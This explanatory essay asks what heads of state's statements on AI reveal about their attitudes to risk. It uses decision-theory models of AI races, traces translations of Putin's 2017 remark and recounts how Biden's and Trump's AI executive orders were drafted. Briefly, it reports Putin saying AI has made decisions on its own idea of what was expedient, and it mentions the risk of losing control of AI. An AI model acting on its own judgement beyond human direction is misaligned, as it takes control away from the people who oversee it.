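# What heads of state say about artificial intelligence, and what it shows about their attitude to risk

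## What a risk attitude is, and why a statement alone cannot show it

A political leader's strong words about artificial intelligence (AI) can come from a taste for risk, but they can equally come from a belief about the odds, a fear of losing to a rival, a wish to impress somebody, or a speechwriter. Some leaders say AI will decide which country leads the world, as Vladimir Putin did in 2017, and others warn of catastrophe. Diplomats, journalists and scholars read such remarks for signs of character, so a leader who talks of winning a race can seem like a gambler, and one who talks of extinction can seem cautious. Interpreting these remarks correctly matters because a small number of people have a large say in how fast their countries build the technology and under what rules.

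Donald Trump's remarks of 13 September 2026 are an example. A day earlier Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down, and reporters travelling with Trump in Ireland asked him about it. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Trump complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than restrain it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

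The man sounds bold, but these statements alone don't show his attitude to risk. "Won't happen" is a claim about odds, and "whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about what there is to gain and lose. Someone who hated risk could hold both beliefs and choose the same policy.

### Odds, stakes and attitude

*Risk perception* is how likely a person thinks a bad outcome is. *Stakes* are how good or bad the person thinks the possible outcomes are, including the outcome of holding back. *Risk attitude* is how willing the person is to accept a gamble when their beliefs about its odds and the value they place on its outcomes are held fixed.

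The usual framework for such choices is expected utility theory. For each act, a person lists the possible outcomes, puts a number on how good each would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The rational choice is the act with the highest total.

Economists judge a person's attitude to risk by how the person values a gamble against a sure thing. *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998) gives the standard test. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. A risk-averse person takes the $100, and a risk-seeking person takes the gamble.

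Textbook theory explains the risk-averse choice by supposing that the second hundred dollars matters less to that person than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) shows what this leaves out with an example of two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so she prefers one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but makes the same choice because she wants to be sure of getting something. Only the second drinker has an attitude to risk in the sense defined above. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents that attitude with a separate mathematical term, a "risk function", which sets how much weight a person puts on the better outcomes of a gamble, as distinct from how probable they are.

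According to prospect theory, which psychologists developed from experiments, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and take more risks when they face a loss. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* applies the theory to four cases in American foreign policy. On this view, the same president could take risks when he thinks his country is losing ground and avoid them when he thinks it is ahead.

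### Three leaders and one speech

Suppose a leader must choose between racing ahead with advanced AI and holding back. Racing yields an outcome worth +100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe. Holding back yields 0. Write q for the leader's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The expected value of racing is then

100(1 − q) − 1,000q = 100 − 1,100q,

which is positive as long as q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A risk-neutral leader races below that figure and holds back above it.

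Leader A believes q is 0.05, so racing is worth 95 − 50 = +45 on average, and A races without any taste for risk. Leader B believes q is 0.2, so racing is worth 80 − 200 = −120 on average, and B races only because he tolerates risk. Leader C also believes q is 0.2, but he thinks that holding back means defeat by a rival, which he values at −300. Racing is therefore the cautious choice for C, in the sense that it has the smaller expected loss.

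| Leader | Believed chance of catastrophe | Expected value of racing | Value of holding back | Weight on success needed to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +45 | 0 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.20 | −120 | 0 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.20 | −120 | −300 | 0.64 |

The last column uses Buchak's formula, which values a gamble with two outcomes by taking the worse one and adding the difference between them, multiplied by a weight w. Here that gives −1,000 + 1,100w. A risk-neutral leader sets w equal to the probability of success, and a risk-averse leader sets it lower. A thinks this probability is 0.95 and needs a weight of 0.91 to race, so A can be slightly risk-averse and still race. B thinks it is 0.80 and would race only with a weight above 0.91, which would make B risk-seeking. C also thinks it is 0.80 but would race with a weight as low as 0.64. If he is more risk-averse than that, he accepts certain defeat,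 because racing has a better average outcome for him but also a wider spread.

All three could say, "We will lead the world in this technology, and we will not let fear stop us," so a listener could not tell from that sentence which of them was speaking.

Research on business often describes people like Leader A. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) cites earlier findings that entrepreneurs differ from other managers in being too optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more. They look like gamblers to an outsider who judges the odds more realistically. In the paper's own experiments, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times, and their preferences switched when the options involved losing time instead of gaining it. Their judgement of which train was riskier switched too, and most of them kept the same preference for more or less *perceived* risk,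 so what looked like a change of attitude was, for them, a change in perception. Investors in a simulated stock market showed the same pattern across winning and losing runs. Weber (2002) later offered a questionnaire that scores perception and attitude separately, because earlier measures had confused them, but researchers can't give it to a president.

Attitude to risk still matters, and an economic model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how both it and the size of the risk affect a decision. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction, a figure he calls made up. A decision-maker with mild risk aversion, 1 on a standard measure, would run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. One who scores 2 would run it for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.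 If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, both refuse to use the AI at all, so a refusal alone would not show which of them would have accepted the one-in-three chance of extinction at the lower yearly risk.

Leader C's reasoning appears in much of the writing on AI races between states. The gap between his −300 and his −1,000 reflects a point in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025): states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, so a model that scores the two alike can understate the temptation to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. When the states are evenly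 matched, the winner takes all and there is little doubt about the technology, the paper's formulas favour pausing against a rival who pauses once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Against a rival who races, catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad. This threshold changes because of the rival's conduct, while the state's own attitude to risk stays the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) goes further. If a rival's AI can ruin everyone, a country cannot escape the catastrophe by holding back, so the harm from it cancels out when the two choices are compared. In a simplified version for Leader C, the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2 whichever country races. Both choices then bring −1,000 with probability 0.2. Otherwise, holding back brings −300 and racing brings +100. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the leader's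 attitude to risk.

That result holds only if the rival will race regardless and the winner alone gets the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the conclusion. They argue that the assumptions that would motivate a race, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply a higher risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. They think cooperation is preferable and achievable. If they are right, a leader who reasons like C has misjudged his situation, which is a different failing from recklessness.

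### Why a bold choice does not settle it either

Like statements, actions can be ambiguous evidence of a leader's attitude to risk. A risk-averse leader also takes an uncertain course when it is attractive enough. O'Neill finds that scholars across the study of international relations infer a liking for risk from the choice of an uncertain course, and he rejects this inference. Hindsight makes the error worse, because scholars tend to find a love of risk behind decisions that failed. O'Neill remarks that one might find such an analysis of Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs but not of his blockade of Cuba, which worked.

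He also reports an examination question that students reliably get wrong. A risk-averse person must choose between a sure outcome with a utility of 100 and an even gamble with an expected utility of 100. Students say she will pick the sure outcome, but she is indifferent, because utilities in the technical sense already include her attitude to risk. The numbers in the three-leader example therefore have to be values of outcomes, not utilities, or "B tolerates risk" would have no meaning.

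O'Neill's deeper objection is that nobody has a scale for national defeat, stalemate and supremacy like the one for money, where the step from $2 to $3 equals the step from $5 to $6. Leader C's −300 for defeat is invented. If defeat were −100 instead, racing, at −120, would be the worse bet, and the same man making the same choice would look like Leader B. An observer who misjudges how much a leader fears defeat will therefore misjudge his attitude to risk.

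O'Neill's remedy is to compare risk attitudes, which requires a sensible matching of the outcomes each leader faces but no definition of risk neutrality. A practical sign is the critical probability, the lowest chance of success at which a person will still take the gamble. If two leaders value the outcomes alike, and one would race at an 80 per cent chance of success while the other insists on 95, the second is more risk-averse. The same method works for one leader at two dates. These comparisons can show that a leader is bolder than another leader, or than she used to be, but not that she is a risk-taker in absolute terms.

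### Attitude, signalling or drafting

So far the leader has meant what he said. That is itself an assumption, and three explanations compete for any striking remark about AI.

A head of state's statement may express a personal attitude to risk. But even a sincere speaker may instead be reporting the odds or the stakes as he sees them.

Heads of state may be signalling when they talk about AI, which means trying to change what an audience believes or does. A president can play down danger to reassure investors, or talk up a race to worry a rival. Much of this is cheap talk, meaning that making the statement carries no direct penalty, whether or not it is true. A public commitment, however, can carry an audience cost, which is the loss of political support a leader suffers for backing down.

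A leader's words may also come from speechwriters, ministries or party offices, and the leader may read them out with conviction or without much thought. The text is then stronger evidence about the institution than about the leader.

These explanations can all be partly true of one text. An adviser may draft a warning because the prime minister is worried, and sharpen it because foreign delegations will be in the room. Trump's remarks in Ireland show how the explanations overlap. Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month and AI had become a major issue in an American election year, so Trump had both foreign and domestic audiences he could address. He was answering reporters' questions, which makes it somewhat less likely that an adviser drafted the remarks. AsiaOne reports that on the flight home he repeated his line about whoever wins AI. A politician might repeat either a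 rehearsed slogan or a firm belief, so the repetition barely favours either explanation. Evidence supports one explanation over another to the degree that it is more probable under the first, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

### Heads of state, heads of government and party leaders

A head of state formally represents the country, while a head of government runs the executive branch. The American president is both. Russia separates the offices, and its president, the head of state, holds more power. In China, the premier heads the government. Xi is head of state, but his authority rests mainly on his post as general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party.

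Britain's head of state is the monarch, who stays out of party politics and opens each session of Parliament by reading a speech that ministers have written, including anything it says about AI. The comparison includes Rishi Sunak and the prime ministers after him, although none of them has been a head of state, because the prime minister leads the government that sets policy on AI. Inferring a speaker's attitude to risk from a statement depends on whether the speaker has the power to act on it, which the title of head of state does not reliably show.

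Getting from a leader's words to a judgement about the leader takes six steps:

1. Fix the exact words, in the original language.
2. Find out who wrote them and for which audience.
3. Compare them over time and between leaders.
4. Score the language for psychological traits.
5. Check it against private records and state action.
6. Combine the results.

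## Recovering the exact words: Putin's 2017 remark on ruling the world

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world. Western writers on AI and world politics have quoted that sentence ever since, usually in English and often without the sentences around it. The translations and omissions have changed what he seems to have meant, so the remark is a good test of the first task, establishing exactly what was said.

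### A lesson for schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge, when the Russian school year begins, Putin gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. According to the Kremlin's official English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online.

The lesson was tied to a careers forum. In a notice on the day, *President of Russia* (2017), the Presidential Library said that staff from the space agency Roscosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre, would help talented pupils choose a profession. The lesson was also a political occasion. *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (Sherwin, 2017) reported that regional elections were due that month and a presidential election the following March, and that many young people had joined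 anti-corruption protests that spring. Alexander Baunov, an analyst at the Carnegie research centre in Moscow, told Sherwin that the lesson was "of course" part of Putin's campaign.

The Kremlin's English transcript contains only Putin's opening remarks, and the famous sentence is not among them. In these remarks he talks about Russia's thousand-year history, foreign competition and the choice of a career. He lists promising fields, including space, energy, biology and cognitive science, but does not mention AI. He must therefore have made the remark later in the event.

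What prompted the remark is unknown. According to Sherwin, the organisers billed the first half hour as Putin's "main lecture", and he also took questions. He may have been answering a pupil, commenting on something he had just seen or using a line from an aide. Without a transcript of the later part, it is unclear whether he had prepared the remark, and the presence of children is not enough reason to treat it as spontaneous.

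A fuller transcript of a meeting six weeks earlier shows who brought up AI. In the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017), a student asks how ready Russia is for "crazy ideas" in biotechnology. Putin replies that biotechnology will be a key area, along with digital technologies and artificial intelligence. The question did not mention AI, so Putin raised it himself. That makes it a little more likely that he did the same in Yaroslavl, but an aide could have briefed him on AI before both events.

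### The sentences around the famous one

Putin made five points about AI in quick succession. He called it the future of all humankind, said it brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to foresee, and said that whoever led in it would rule the world. He then objected to anyone having a monopoly on it, and promised that if Russia led, it would share AI as it shares nuclear technology. People who quote him usually leave out the last two points, and some also leave out his mention of threats.

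Three English versions of the remark circulated early. The Associated Press published one the same day, in *Putin* (2017). RT, a broadcaster funded by the Russian state, published another, and East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* repeated most of it. The third appeared on GantNews, a local news site in Pennsylvania.

| Point | Associated Press | RT, as quoted by East-West Digital News | GantNews |
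|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | "difficult to predict now" | "difficult to predict" | "difficult to foresee today" |
| Leadership | the leader "will be the ruler of the world" | the leader "will become the ruler of the world" | the leader "will become the ruler of the world" |
| Monopoly | "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win one | no one should "monopolize" the field | no single "pair of hands" should have one |
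| Sharing | Russia would share its know-how | as Russia shares "our nuclear technologies today" | as Russia does with "atomic and nuclear technology" |

When separate translators agree on a detail, it was probably in the original. Two of the three versions have "now" or "today" after the threats, so Putin very likely said that the threats were hard to predict *at present*. RT's version lacks that word, which makes the threats sound unpredictable in principle. Yet RT's wording is the one that spread. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, quoted it and credited RT, as did many others.

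Putin's offer to share AI is also less generous than it sounds in English. Russia shares civil nuclear technology largely by having Rosatom build reactors abroad under contract. If it shared AI the same way, other countries would buy it and might come to depend on the supplier.

### "Ruler" or "lord"

The Russian noun translated as "ruler" is *властелин* (*vlastelin*), which is literary and a little old-fashioned. The ordinary word for someone who governs a country is *pravitel*. The Russian title of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* is *Vlastelin kolets*. Putin's phrase, *vlastelin mira*, is also the title of a 1926 science-fiction novel by Alexander Belyaev about an inventor who controls people's thoughts with a machine. Sputnik's *Hello, Vladimir Vladimirovich!* (2017), an English page from another Russian state outlet, uses "Lord of the World", which comes closer to the tone.

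"Ruler" is an acceptable translation, since the Russian word means someone with mastery over others. But it makes the sentence sound like a sober forecast about government, while a Russian teenager might have heard the exaggeration of an adventure story. The more exaggerated the expression is, the less we can infer from it about how much power Putin literally expected AI to bring.

Journalists' paraphrases changed the meaning more than the translators did. In the quoted sentence, power goes to whoever becomes the *leader* in AI. The Associated Press paraphrased this as whoever "reaches a breakthrough", and AIwire's *Putin* (2017), which relied on the Associated Press, as whoever is "first to build breakthrough artificial intelligence technology". RT's own article, archived in two versions by News Sniffer, introduced the quotation with "whoever masters it first". A country can lead a field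 for years, lose the lead and regain it, but being first to a breakthrough happens only once, so the journalists added the idea of a race with a finishing line.

AIwire also placed the meeting in Moscow, probably because of the Associated Press dateline, which gives the city a story was filed from and not necessarily where the event happened.

### High stakes, but no odds

Putin's sentence was about stakes, in the sense set out earlier, because he claimed that leadership in AI would bring enormous power. He did not name Russia there as the likely winner, and in his opening remarks he had told the pupils that some countries had far more people and more effective technology.

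Putin gave no odds of disaster, and he admitted that he couldn't when he said the threats were hard to predict. He also didn't say that the prize was worth the threats.

Taking the sentence literally makes it even less revealing about his attitude to risk. Leader C, who valued defeat by a rival at −300, needed a weight of 0.64 on success to race. Suppose he comes to believe that a victorious rival would rule the world, and marks defeat down to −900. Racing is still worth −1,000 + 1,100w, where w is that weight, so he now prefers it whenever

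−1,000 + 1,100w > −900,

or w is above about 0.09. Almost anybody would race on those terms, however much they disliked risk. The higher a leader believes the stakes of losing to be, the less a decision to race tells an observer about his character.

Putin's objection to a monopoly is weak evidence that he is cautious. A cautious person would want to narrow the gap between winning and losing, and preventing a monopoly does that. But any country that expects to come second has a reason to oppose a monopoly, whether its leader is timid or reckless, and Russia was behind the United States and China in AI.

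### How the remark became proof of a race

On 4 September, three days after the lesson, Elon Musk tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017) presented this as a reply to Putin, although the tweet mentioned Russia only in a list, after China. *WIRED* began an article on an AI arms race with a joke about Putin giving students "tips on planetary domination". The extract in CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race*, a university blog post, omits Putin's mention of threats, so the sentence about humankind is followed directly by the one about ruling the world.

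Scholars used the quotation too. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with it and credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". The excerpt includes his mention of threats but ends before his remarks about a monopoly and his offer to share.

The military news site The War Zone was more careful in *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, despite the headline. It mentioned Putin's offer to share and pointed out that he had not been speaking specifically about military AI. It also reported his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender", which supports the darker reading.

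The remark shows that Putin thought it useful, or at least harmless, to tell a national audience that AI would bring great power. Foreign governments could react to it whatever he meant, so it may have encouraged a race without being evidence that Russia had joined one. To judge whether Russia had, an observer would need to look at what it spent and built.

### What Putin has said since

Putin has spoken about AI often since 2017, mostly at two annual events. One is AI Journey, a conference run by Russia's largest bank, the state-controlled Sber. The other is the meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, which brings together Russian and foreign experts on world politics.

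In 2017 Putin objected to anyone having a monopoly on AI and offered Russian technology to the world, but by 2026 he was talking mainly about protecting Russia from other countries' technology. At AI Journey in November 2023 he called a specifically Western monopoly unacceptable and complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture. At the same conference in 2025 he treated reliance on foreign models as a threat to Russia's sovereignty and ordered a national task force on AI. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that at AI Journey on 26 November 2026 he warned that Russia must not end up where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops. He added that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing.

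A second lasting theme in Putin's remarks is that nobody can stop AI. At Valdai in November 2024, he said it was "impossible to ban". Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the Education Ministry then rewrote a "patriotic" school lesson around his remarks, and that this was the first time a presidential speech had changed the course mid-semester. Vesti's *Путин призвал не вводить избыточные запреты при развитии ИИ в России* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he again argued against excessive prohibitions, while also calling for protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses.

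Someone who believes that a ban cannot work sees no safe option to turn down, so Putin's opposition to bans does not show boldness. He has not opposed all regulation. At Valdai on 1 October 2026 he said that the world needed to work out rules for using AI in good time, according to RIA Novosti's *Миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ, заявил Путин* (2026).

His warnings have become more specific. At AI Journey in 2020 he said that AI carried dangers. In *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Humans must control machines"), a Russian extract from the transcript, he compares AI with nuclear energy because people decide how carefully to use both. In 2017 he had used nuclear technology as an example of something Russia shares. At Valdai in 2026 he was less sure that people would stay in charge. He said that AI had already been seen making decisions based on its own understanding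 of what was expedient, in civilian and military uses, and that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility.

In the same speech, Putin warned of "digital totalitarianism", according to *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), a report in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He cited experts who worry that somebody could use AI to make everyone alike, and said himself that this would be as grim and inhuman as the totalitarian societies of the past. He did not say how likely he thought such a system was.

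Putin's later remarks about AI were more modest than his claim about ruling the world. According to Sputnik, he said at AI Journey in 2026 that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He also doubted that the most expensive AI projects would pay off and mentioned the danger to banks that lend to them, though he still said that Russia should be at the forefront. He may have changed his mind about the stakes, or he may have found it convenient to play down the value of a lead that other countries were closer to gaining.

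The 2026 conference also led to a new misquotation, this time in Russian. The headline of RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) has Putin saying that AI could become an even more powerful *weapon* (*оружие*, *oruzhie*) in human hands. In the quotation below it, he says *орудие* (*orudie*), which differs by one letter. That word can mean an artillery piece, but here it means a tool, because he goes on to say that people can use it to create as well as to do harm. Sputnik's English summary used "weapon" and left out the part about creating, which made the remark sound more menacing than it was.

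Putin made what sounds like his most direct comment on his own courage during a visit to Novosibirsk in August 2026. NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026) reports that he told young teachers and students that AI might divide people into an intellectual elite and those who "just press buttons". When the conversation turned to the threats from AI, a young scientist told him he had nothing to fear. Putin replied, "And I've never been afraid of anything."

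The English version of the article garbles the start of this exchange, so the scientist seems both to ask about the threats and to answer. Putin most likely asked the question. If so, he was curious enough about the dangers to raise them himself, which the boast alone would not suggest. The boast is weak evidence of his attitude to risk because it was a quick reply to a compliment and committed him to nothing. He may also have been fearless because he thought he was safe.

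### A checklist for fixing a text

1. **Full text.** Start with the leader's own office, and check whether its transcript covers the whole event or only the opening remarks. A complete recording is better still. If only press quotations survive, compare several and note who translated each one.
2. **Original language.** Find the words that carry the claim and keep them beside the translation. Check headlines against the quotations beneath them, even when both are in the original language.
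3. **Occasion.** Record the date, the place, the audience and what happened just before the leader spoke. Do not take the venue from a dateline.
4. **Prepared or not.** Look for a script, or for the question that the leader was answering. If neither turns up, write "unknown" and draw no conclusion from how spontaneous the words sound.
5. **Omitted sentences.** Restore at least what came immediately before and after. Separate the leader's words from the journalist's paraphrase, and the leader's own opinions from those he attributes to others.

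## Finding out who wrote the words

Once an observer has the exact words, they need to find out who chose them, because wording can show less about a leader's attitude to risk when the leader chose less of it. A president may answer a reporter without notes, read out a page by a speechwriter, or sign an order that dozens of officials have argued over.

### Speeches and the people who draft them

White House speechwriters draft most of an American president's prepared speeches. Policy advisers and the relevant departments comment on the draft, and the president then changes as much or as little as he likes. Officials look for factual errors and for promises the government can't keep, so their review tends to make a speech more careful than its first draft.

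A speech that sounds like the leader may still be somebody else's work, because speechwriters train themselves to imitate their clients. Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, interviewed Alan Perlman, who wrote for executives at General Motors and Kraft Foods. A few weeks into his job at General Motors, Perlman asked a vice president what the chairman should say in a coming speech, and the vice president told him to write a first draft. Perlman realised he would have to be the chairman's "alter-intellect", supplying the ideas as well as the phrasing. Most presidents have talked about politics for decades before they hire a writer, so they probably depend less on one than that chairman did. On a new and technical subject such as AI, they may depend on one almost as much.

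### Separating Reagan from his staff

Statistical analysis can sometimes distinguish a leader's prose from his staff's. Between 1975 and 1979, before he became president, Ronald Reagan gave more than 1,000 short radio talks. Airoldi, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Who Wrote Ronald Reagan's Radio Addresses?*, had 679 drafts in Reagan's handwriting and evidence that aides had drafted 39 other talks. They wanted to know who wrote another 312. To enlarge the sample of staff writing, they added 30 newspaper columns by Peter Hannaford, Reagan's main collaborator.

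They looked for words that the writers used at different rates whatever the topic, mostly small ones such as "by" and "that". They then calculated how probable the word counts in each unattributed talk would be if Reagan had written it, and how probable if an aide had. In the simplest version, a writer who uses a word m times per talk on average will use it x times in a given talk with probability

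e⁻ᵐ mˣ / x!

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Reagan uses some word twice per talk and Hannaford uses it once. A talk that contains the word four times is then

(e⁻² × 2⁴) ÷ (e⁻¹ × 1⁴) ≈ 5.9

times as probable if Reagan wrote it. Starting from even odds, the researchers combined such ratios for a few dozen words. Their preferred model also allowed for the habit of repeating an expression one has just used.

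The researchers concluded that Reagan drafted 167 of the 312 talks himself and had help with the other 145. When they tested their best model on texts whose author they knew, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Reagan wrote 679 of the 748 known texts, so a program that always answered "Reagan" would be right 91 per cent of the time. The staff texts are a harder test, and the results on them were about three times as variable.

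In the same project, spelling and punctuation proved to be unreliable evidence of authorship. They at first seemed to identify Reagan perfectly, but Airoldi, Fienberg and Skinner (2007) explain in *Whose Ideas?* that he spelled inconsistently and that typists had changed his drafts. Official transcripts of speeches have the same weakness because the transcriber chooses the punctuation.

In radio talks he wrote by hand in 1977 and 1978, Reagan mocked the treaty that limited missile defences and questioned whether the Soviet Union accepted "mutual assured destruction", the doctrine that each side stays safe by being able to destroy the other. In 1983, as president, he launched a missile-defence programme that broke with this doctrine. Anyone who had credited the talks to his aides would have missed an early sign of the programme.

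The method needs a large sample of texts by a known author, and no current leader has published hundreds of handwritten drafts about AI. It also fails on short quotations, such as Putin's sentence about ruling the world, which contains too few words to compare.

### How an executive order reaches the president

An executive order is a written instruction from the American president to the government, and it can have the force of law. *Executive Order 11030* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962), which John F. Kennedy signed, sets out the formal process for preparing one. An agency sends its draft to the president's budget office with a letter explaining its purpose. If the budget director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, who checks its form and legality, then to the Office of the Federal Register, which corrects errors, and finally to the president.

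In practice the budget office also circulates the draft to every interested agency. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, says at least three drafts and three rounds of comments are common, and cites research finding that direct presidential involvement at this stage is "the exception rather than the rule". The president receives the finished text with a memo on any remaining disagreements.

In *A Norm Restored?*, Christian Bale, a former budget official, writes that the sponsor who drafts the first version of an order "has the pen", and that agency lawyers may argue heatedly over a single word because it could change what their agency is allowed to do. A careful phrase about AI risk in an order may therefore result from a dispute over jurisdiction.

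The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige found that agencies outside the president's executive office wrote almost all of the text in 44 to 49 per cent of presidential orders, according to the Cato Institute. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* describes the sample as more than 500 signed orders and over 200 drafts that no president issued.

Presidents can skip the procedure, and Donald Trump often did in his first term. Bale reports that White House officials drafted the 2017 order restricting travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, and that it apparently never reached the budget office. But skipping the agencies does not mean that the president wrote the text himself. Budget staff suspected that several early orders came from Stephen Miller, an adviser, so the drafting may simply have passed from one set of officials to another.

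### Biden's order of October 2023

Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Several people had a large part in it, but it is not clear who wrote which passage. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in charge of AI strategy. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Reed called Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, a "driving force" behind the order. ABC News reports that Barack Obama also helped, consulting company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach and discussing AI with Biden over lunch in June.

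An official told ABC News that Biden was involved "at every turn" in the drafting. If so, he was an exception to the usual practice. The profile *Arati Prabhakar* describes how Prabhakar, his chief science adviser, showed him ChatGPT about six months before he signed. They asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a six-year-old and turn it into a legal brief and a song. Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use the technology.

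*Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, an Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien (2023), gives the fullest account. Reed told the reporters that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Zients recalled Biden telling him that the government could not move at its normal pace. Four days before the signing, Biden met his aides to review and finalise the order, in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

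Boak and O'Brien also report that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film doesn't explain the order, because Prabhakar's demonstration came before the film's release in July, and Reed's joke suggests that Biden was already worried.

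All these witnesses worked for Biden or with him, and an administration announcing a major policy has a strong reason to present its president as engaged. The specific details, such as the length of the meeting, deserve more trust than the general praise. Together, their accounts make it likely that Biden cared about the subject and discussed the order at length, but they don't connect him to any particular clause. The word "alarmed" describes his risk perception and leaves his risk attitude open.

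### Trump and Executive Order 14409

The history of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is better documented, because he publicly refused an earlier version. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and limited its release for fear that hackers would use it. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), officials then spent weeks negotiating an order under which AI companies could voluntarily let security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea.

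Trump was due to sign on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand, when technology executives were already on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", and said that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had spoken to him between the previous night and that morning. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced AI. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier in the week that he would not oppose voluntary testing. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks later told Trump the testing could turn into licensing in practice, slow down new models and be easy for a future president to make compulsory. Semafor reports that the campaign also found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But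 that same week more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release.

Another explanation gives the lobbyists less credit. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". This source opposed the draft, calling it unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", and was describing the president as a natural ally. Both explanations could be true, since Sacks would have found it easier to persuade a man who already disliked regulation.

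Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the requested period of early access had dropped from 90 days to 30. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 30 days in the signed text end when a company releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and those partners may have it for some time before the public does.

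The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main provisions on AI models are these:

- Agencies must set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Within 60 days, agencies must design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' early access, and help choose the trusted partners.
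- The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, with companies taking part voluntarily, to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Defense One describes the last provision as forbidding agencies to impose licensing. The wording is weaker than that, because it means only that this section of the order doesn't give them the power. An agency that already has that power under another law keeps it.

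Some of the text clearly comes from bargaining between agencies. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, but the intelligence agencies competed for the job. In the final version, the National Security Agency makes the decisions and consults several bodies, including Commerce. According to Defense One, the final text specifies that Commerce will act through its standards institute, which the earlier draft did not. The Treasury kept its leading role, although someone in industry had complained to Axios that it lacked expertise in software flaws.

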